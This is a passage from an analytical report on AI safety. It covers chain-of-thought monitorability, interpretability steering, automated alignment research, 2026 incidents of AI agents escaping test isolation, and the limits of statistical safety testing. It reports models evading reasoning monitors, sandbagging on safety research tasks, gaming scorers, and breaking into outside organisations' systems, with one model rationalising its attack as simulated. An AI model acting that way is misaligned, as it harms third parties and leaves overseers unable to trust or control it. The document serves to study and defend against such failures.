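The last claim matters most for the other three, because if such reasoning is undetectable, finding no subversion means much less.

### What researchers can read inside a model

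Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a classifier that recognises a concept, such as deception, in the model's activations. Probes need labelled examples, so they work best for things researchers already know to look for. A more open-ended tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can then try to name each pattern by looking at the text that activates it. Teams in the Marks audit used sparse autoencoders to look for the hidden aim.

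Researchers built such tools partly because a single unit in a network, called a neuron, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. But a claim from October 2026, described by Mowshowitz in *AI #191*, holds that most neurons have a single meaning people can understand, and that labelling them one by one is feasible. He called this excellent news that should lower estimates of how hard the problem is, but thought the first reactions exaggerated it. Even with a complete set of labels, auditors would still have to work out how the labelled parts combine into an aim.

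Interpretability may also help with evaluation awareness. If researchers can find the pattern of activations that corresponds to "this is a test", they can suppress it and see how the model behaves. Changing activations in this way is called steering. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, which are optional notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles, more often in tests than in real use. They then steered the model towards treating its situation as real. It behaved as it did in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. The researchers had found the steering pattern in a copy of the model from before this training, so they had not fitted it to the habit they wanted to switch off.

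Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. When its researchers suppressed some of the patterns linked to fake or suspicious situations, the model misbehaved more often. Ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and Anthropic could detect this by inspecting it.

Steering is only a partial correction. Researchers may miss some of the patterns by which a model recognises a test, and steering may also change other aspects of its behaviour. Hua and colleagues could check that steering had worked because they had trained the model to behave a certain way in real use. Developers of a superintelligence would be using steering to find out how it would behave, with no independent knowledge of its behaviour to check the result against.

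### Why written reasoning helps, and why it may not last

Most of the strongest models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes this as a unique opportunity for safety because overseers can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

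*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning is so revealing. The usual design of a language model limits how much it can work out before producing the next word, so it has to write down its steps on hard problems, much as people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Models have also been bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

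Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. Developers could therefore choose the model that is easier to monitor, but it would need more computing power and time.

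Korbak also lists four threats to readable reasoning. Models may drift from ordinary English as training rewards whatever gets results. Developers may penalise bad thoughts directly, which teaches a model to stop writing them down. Training on final answers can indirectly have a similar effect. New designs may let models do more of their reasoning in activations, where nobody can read it.

In March 2026 the second of Korbak's reasons still held. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By September this had changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast, a technology news site.

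OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

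OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This is an important limit, because a model that can evade monitoring when told to may not do so otherwise. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, some of which do not alter the signals that a model gives to its monitors.

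The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This could be because it misbehaved less or because its misbehaviour was harder to see. Astra also respected security boundaries better in a new set of alignment tests, which supports the first explanation. Still, a fall in monitorability weakens the evidence for good alignment even when alignment has improved. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

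GPT-6.2 Astra continued the trend and, in some tests, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz acknowledges that monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Causes of the decline, and a possible repair

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of this decline at OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. They measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it does write. Better basic training and some design changes increased the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. In some tests, according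 to Inc. Russia's summary, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. Pachocki and colleagues still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

This supports the tractability claim, because it suggests that the process that makes models more capable also weakens one of the most useful methods of oversight. Companies' design choices matter too. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. The experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted models, wants companies to disclose how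 much reasoning their designs allow without written steps, and wants outsiders to verify what they disclose.

Pachocki returned to the problem in an essay on 22 November 2026. He proposed a common measure, but it is a measure of capability, and monitorability comes in because he expects it to fall as capability rises. The measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's figures for its logarithm:

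| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text | Model or abilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, which could make productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in computer security and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Further abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot specify |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, as a geometric average over the text. At 0.7, it would be about 50%. Pachocki expects present auditing methods to get worse as models approach that level, and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they have something like a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

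Davidmanheim (2026) objects that companies could not simply compare their figures, because they divide text into tokens differently (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each 50%, which also makes 25% for the word. Both models predict the word equally well, but the log-perplexity per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Measuring per word or per character would remove this difference if the companies used the same test text, but it would still not show how well overseers can follow a particular model's reasoning.

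Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, H(Y) is an observer's uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If half of a model's answers are harmful, an observer who has read nothing has one bit of uncertainty about whether the next answer will be. If reading the reasoning lets the observer predict this with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. This training does not use a monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool.

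The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor in different ways, including training one against a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not been degraded. These results count against the tractability claim because they suggest that falling monitorability results partly from choices developers can change. However, reasoning can help predict what a model will do without revealing why, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a model as capable as Astra or on one that was trying to resist it.

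### AI systems as alignment researchers

Safety research might keep up if AI systems could do much of it. The Claude agents in the previous section's weak-to-strong experiment tried to improve a single score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten faults to fix, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model, tested them and shared the results.

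The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result on several tests. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero instead of the 40% given by an ordinary average. This stopped the agents from neglecting any test. They also used a separate check to reject methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

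The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a first sign that a model might help to align a stronger successor, though the early version had already received some alignment training and the score covered only the ten faults.

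Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to suggest methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas as the agents could. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

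A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or choose its evidence selectively.

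These are some of the strongest results against the tractability claim, but they cover only faults that people already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research relies instead on judgements that are hard to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with an error that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then be confident about a system they had failed to align.

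*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Mowshowitz, describes an AI model that did worse on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research. OpenAI staff noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown the problem.

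OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams said they had no evidence that Astra was doing this strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Whatever the cause, such a gap slows safety research relative to capabilities research, and the usual monitoring missed this one. The gap supports the tractability claim more directly than Astra's results in adversarial tests because it first appeared in ordinary work.

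Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match how much it could speed up basic training. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could try many ideas because each took only about 30 minutes to train. Some of the worst faults may appear only after a model has been working for days, and if each trial took two days, an agent with 48 hours would get one attempt.

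## Safeguard failures and successes in real use

Developers also need safeguards that work when training fails to make a model safe. In 2026, AI agents at several companies got past isolation and monitoring, or ran without them, and reached systems whose owners were not involved in the tests.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, mainly OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic later extended and partly retracted. The other cases in the table come from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* and AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The AndreyEx article is a second-hand account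 in Russian.

| Incident | Safeguard that should have held | What happened | Harm | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | A test environment with no internet access | The model broke into outside systems | Unauthorised access | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models, from April | The same | The models broke into three organisations | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred database rows, and harmful code that ran on 15 systems | Up to three months |
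| Claude Mythos, April | Access for selected testers only | Members of a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the model | Regular use, though reportedly not for hacking | Press report on 21 April |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Isolation from the internet and from each other | Agents got online and broke into Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories | OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended |
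| OpenAI agent in training, 20 September (alleged) | A sandbox strengthened after July | The agent reached an outside chatbot | Unauthorised internet access | Minutes, but the run went on for two more hours |
| Gemini agents and Epoch AI, 20 October | The website's own security | About 40 agents searched the live site for passwords and confidential records | More than 200 attempts to reach test logs | Epoch noticed during the attempts |

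### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so safety depended mostly on isolation. Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

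METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents therefore looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

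The agents' written reasoning suggests that they knew the attack was wrong. Of 533 agents that had been in touch with the group for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. At least one refused, and called another agent's activity malicious in reasoning quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

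METR's account has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, could not run the main model themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and those dates excluded the first warning signs.

In May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, so they shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

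Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with the attack.

The monitoring had raised alarms, but OpenAI writes that the senior staff responsible for incidents, who could have stopped the test, did not know in early July how significant the agents' messages were. The barriers were not independent, because one weak point let the agents both contact each other and reach the internet. OpenAI now says each security goal needs several independent controls.

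### Anthropic's change of mind

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that had built the exercises.

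The connection was open, so no model had to break out. That is evidence about the operators, not about how well isolation can work. The models' use of the connection is evidence about alignment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then wrote that the internet it could reach was simulated. Developers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test, but Mythos 5 behaved badly while stating that everything around it was simulated. A newer research model stopped once it decided that its target was real.

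In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that reading after a longer study. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's good behaviour also seemed partly due to luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now says its models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks.

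In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. The office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argued in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first review had also missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Such attacks were therefore very rare across Anthropic's runs. But most runs gave the model neither an order to attack something nor an open connection, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what happens when a model has both.

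### Cases at other companies

Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that incidents at all three companies involved the testing vendor Irregular. Because the incidents share a vendor, one faulty setup could explain several of them, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than their number suggests.

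It does not explain the October case, in which a different company, Trajectory Labs, ran the agents. Trajectory Labs asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. These instructions were extreme, but nobody told the agents to break into anything. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential records, and some impersonated its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

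OpenAI's agents also caused trouble beyond Hugging Face. In October the company said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK reports that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 cases public. The complaint cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The allegations are untested, and an agent that escaped OpenAI's control did not necessarily attack anyone successfully. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

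### How often agents overstep in government tests

A list of incidents does not show how often agents overstep, because nobody knows how many agents had the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published some rates. In tests it reported in August, 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, included unsanctioned actions, for a total of 19 such actions. If the runs were independent, the true share of runs with unsanctioned actions could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%.

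The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 ran without its cyber safeguards and that the Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Because no misconfiguration caused the result, it is better evidence about the models' restraint than Anthropic's own incidents are.

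In September the Institute reported on a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, run before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol had often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never had.

Both results could be right. The Institute counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as how often it tries, so a more capable model could score higher without attempting more attacks. The two tests may also have prompted attacks in different ways. In either case, a developer cannot assume that a result of zero in its own tests will hold in someone else's.

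### Warning shot or bad housekeeping

Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost little, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also notes that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at his own company, so he doesn't regard the failure as OpenAI's alone. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

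The more sceptical reading is that OpenAI ran its tests badly. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The agents also may not have been hostile. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. And an AI can be very good at hacking but far from superintelligent. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general capabilities.

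The sceptics are right that better management would probably have stopped the attack, since OpenAI had several chances to end it. But poor management does not explain why hundreds of agents knowingly left their task to attack another company. The agents' lack of malice is not very reassuring, because they took credentials and control of servers only for a test score. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, except that some agents did not prioritise their own survival and took risks that ended their own runs to help the others.

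Amodei's forecast is harder to assess. The incidents support his view that current agents are sometimes willing to do harm, but he gives no calculation for how soon they could take over the internet. He also advocates a slowdown that includes rival companies, which would reduce the competitive pressure on his own.

The two kinds of failure have different implications for superintelligence. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier by finding flaws nobody knew about, and a stronger system would probably also get through a barrier like that. An open internet connection is almost no evidence of how well a properly closed one would work. Still, careful companies made basic mistakes and sometimes took months to notice them, and a safeguard for a superintelligence would have to work when run by organisations like these.

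Even careful developers switch off some safeguards during capability tests because they need to know what a model can do without them. The models they understand least therefore run with the fewest protections. During these tests, isolation has to work on its own unless developers add other safeguards that do not affect the results.

### Safeguards against misuse

Deployed AI products rely on refusals, classifiers and account checks to stop people who want to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes clear improvement in these safeguards. Testers needed hours of expert work to defeat some models' protections against biological misuse, compared with minutes for a model released six months earlier. But the Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied greatly between companies and kinds of request.

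Part of the improvement comes from testing. Government testers report weaknesses, and the developer fixes them before more people find them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits testers from the Institute and its American counterpart with materially improving the security of the company's systems. When attacks take longer, a company also has more time to notice and close a suspicious account. This may deter an amateur, but not necessarily a well-funded group.

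Access limits can fail in a simpler way. The forum members who used Claude Mythos in April gained access on the first day of its release, which Anthropic had restricted because the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. They reportedly did not use it for hacking, so the lack of damage depended on their choice.

Criminals are also using AI more. In November Google said it had found what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Hackers who wrote their technical notes in Russian used AI agents to search for software flaws and develop attacks without human help. They targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. If the hackers used a commercial service, its safeguards did not stop them, but most of those safeguards would have been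 absent if they ran a published model on their own computers.

### Why published weights remove most safeguards

Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and run them. Outside researchers can then inspect the models directly, and users do not depend on one company's permission. But publishing the weights has the same effect on safeguards as having them stolen. The classifiers, monitoring and account checks on the developer's computers do not cover downloaded copies, and the developer cannot see what a copy is doing or switch it off.

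Refusals do come with the weights, but a user can remove them with a modest amount of further training. A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, filtered text about certain biological dangers out of the data for small models. The models resisted a great deal of later training on that material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. General skills such as programming, which people need for ordinary work as well as for cyberattacks, are much harder to filter out.

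A developer also cannot recall published weights, so copies remain in use even if someone discovers a serious fault a month after release. Publishing a model capable of causing a catastrophe would rule out containment in the narrow sense, leaving only the model's own alignment and whatever defences other people had built. One developer could do this even if every other company kept its models contained.

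### Attempts that failed, and no catastrophe so far

Some safeguards worked in 2026. A public software library automatically removed harmful code about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 published it there. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and cut off the agents' access. OpenAI allegedly noticed the September escape within minutes, much faster than in July, although the run did not stop automatically.

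Later tests suggest that safeguards in released products would have stopped much of the damage. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for customers. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. Anthropic reports that one set of its classifiers would have blocked all three of its main incidents and another would have blocked two of them.

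These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew which incidents they were trying to catch. Even so, an Anthropic monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive. Monitors that judge actions without trusting the model's explanation would be harder to mislead in this way.

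Nobody can give a full count of how often safeguards have succeeded. Attacks that a classifier blocks immediately rarely become news, and companies do not publish comparable totals of attempts and failures. Incident lists therefore make safeguards look worse than they are. But the lists also omit successful attacks that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's January incident, for example, went undiscovered until August.

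No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that safeguards work. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 20% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, there would have been about a 41% chance of none in all four years. The real risk was probably much lower, because earlier models were not capable enough to cause one. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 to be low, so we would expect no catastrophe from them even if their safeguards were poor.

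## What it would take to show that containment is reliable

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that containment is reliable, but a long enough record of deliberate tests could be strong evidence. Suppose a safeguard has the same probability p of failing in every test, and no result affects another. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

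Drug companies use the rule of three when a side effect never appears in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. After 3,000 patients without a case, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. By the same rule, it takes about three million tests without a failure to show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7 million.

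Whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough depends on how often the system has a chance to fail. If a superintelligent system carried out a million tasks a day, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, there would be about one catastrophe a day on average. For a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, the rate would have to be below about one in 360 billion tasks, and showing that would take more than a trillion tests without a failure.

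The table gives the time needed if a developer tests 10,000 copies of a system at once.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time if each test takes a minute | Time if each test takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 minute | 1 day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 hours | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 7 months | 820 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 570 years | 820,000 years |

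Developers can get quite far with short tests because AI systems are easy to copy, which lets them repeat each test many times. Long tests are much harder to repeat that often, and agents that work for days have more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot answering one question.

### What engineers found in 1993

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they put computers in control of aircraft. A common requirement for civil aircraft was that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once per billion operating hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

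In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is that the chance of it running for a further t hours without failing is

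R(t) = t₀ / (t + t₀).

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. For a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours in testing without failing. An engineer who expects a million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test.

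Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In command and control system data analysed by Littlewood and Strigini, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 as total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long run without failures. This is a particular problem for AI developers, who often respond to bad behaviour with more training, which can change the whole model.

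A good track record is not enough to show that containment is reliable. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody had any prior view of its chances, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, the next product would still have a 1-in-22 chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, but AI developers usually try to build something more capable than their last model.

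Both 1993 papers were about proving reliability, and neither shows that the software was unreliable. Some complex systems have turned out to be extremely dependable in use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the common reading of their work that there is one fixed limit for all software. They accept that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program marking the results is right. They still consider their basic message valid.

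### Why AI tests count for less

The calculations so far assume that tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported on a model that staff had begun to use for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before its release to staff had not captured, and the company paused access to it. OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the kinds of task a model will get and how long it will work on them. This is sensible advice for a model doing familiar work, but nobody knows what a typical month of work for a superintelligence would look like, so testers cannot draw a representative sample from it.

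The tests also have to be independent. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack were influencing each other, so counting each one as a separate test would be a serious mistake. Even copies of one model that never communicate can share a fault. Running the same copy on a million similar tasks may be closer to repeating one test than to running a million independent ones.

A test counts as clean only if the checker would have noticed a failure. If the checker notices a fraction d of failures, n tests with no observed failures show only, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/(dn). A checker that catches one failure in ten therefore needs ten times as many tests as one that catches every failure. Nobody can measure d when an AI works above the level of the best human experts and people cannot check its work.

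The worst problem is that an AI model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, may behave differently when tested, unlike an aircraft's control software. If it recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of them, only 30,000 of three million clean tests reveal anything about real use. That supports a failure rate of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. If it recognises every test, no number of tests is enough. More testing might make things worse if developers keep retraining the model until it passes.

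### Layers that fail together

Developers could avoid testing any one safeguard so extensively by combining several weaker ones. Six safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful attempts would together let through one in a million if their misses were unrelated. A few hundred tests of each safeguard would be enough to measure its miss rate.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts, and a tenth of each one's misses come from a common cause, such as a flaw in the computer system they all run on. That cause alone lets through 1% of attempts. Unrelated misses add a little under 0.1%, so the total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% that independent safeguards would let through. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness would hardly lower the total.

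| Share of each safeguard's misses with a common cause | Attempts that pass three safeguards | Attempts that pass six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Aviation researchers hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Each version failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

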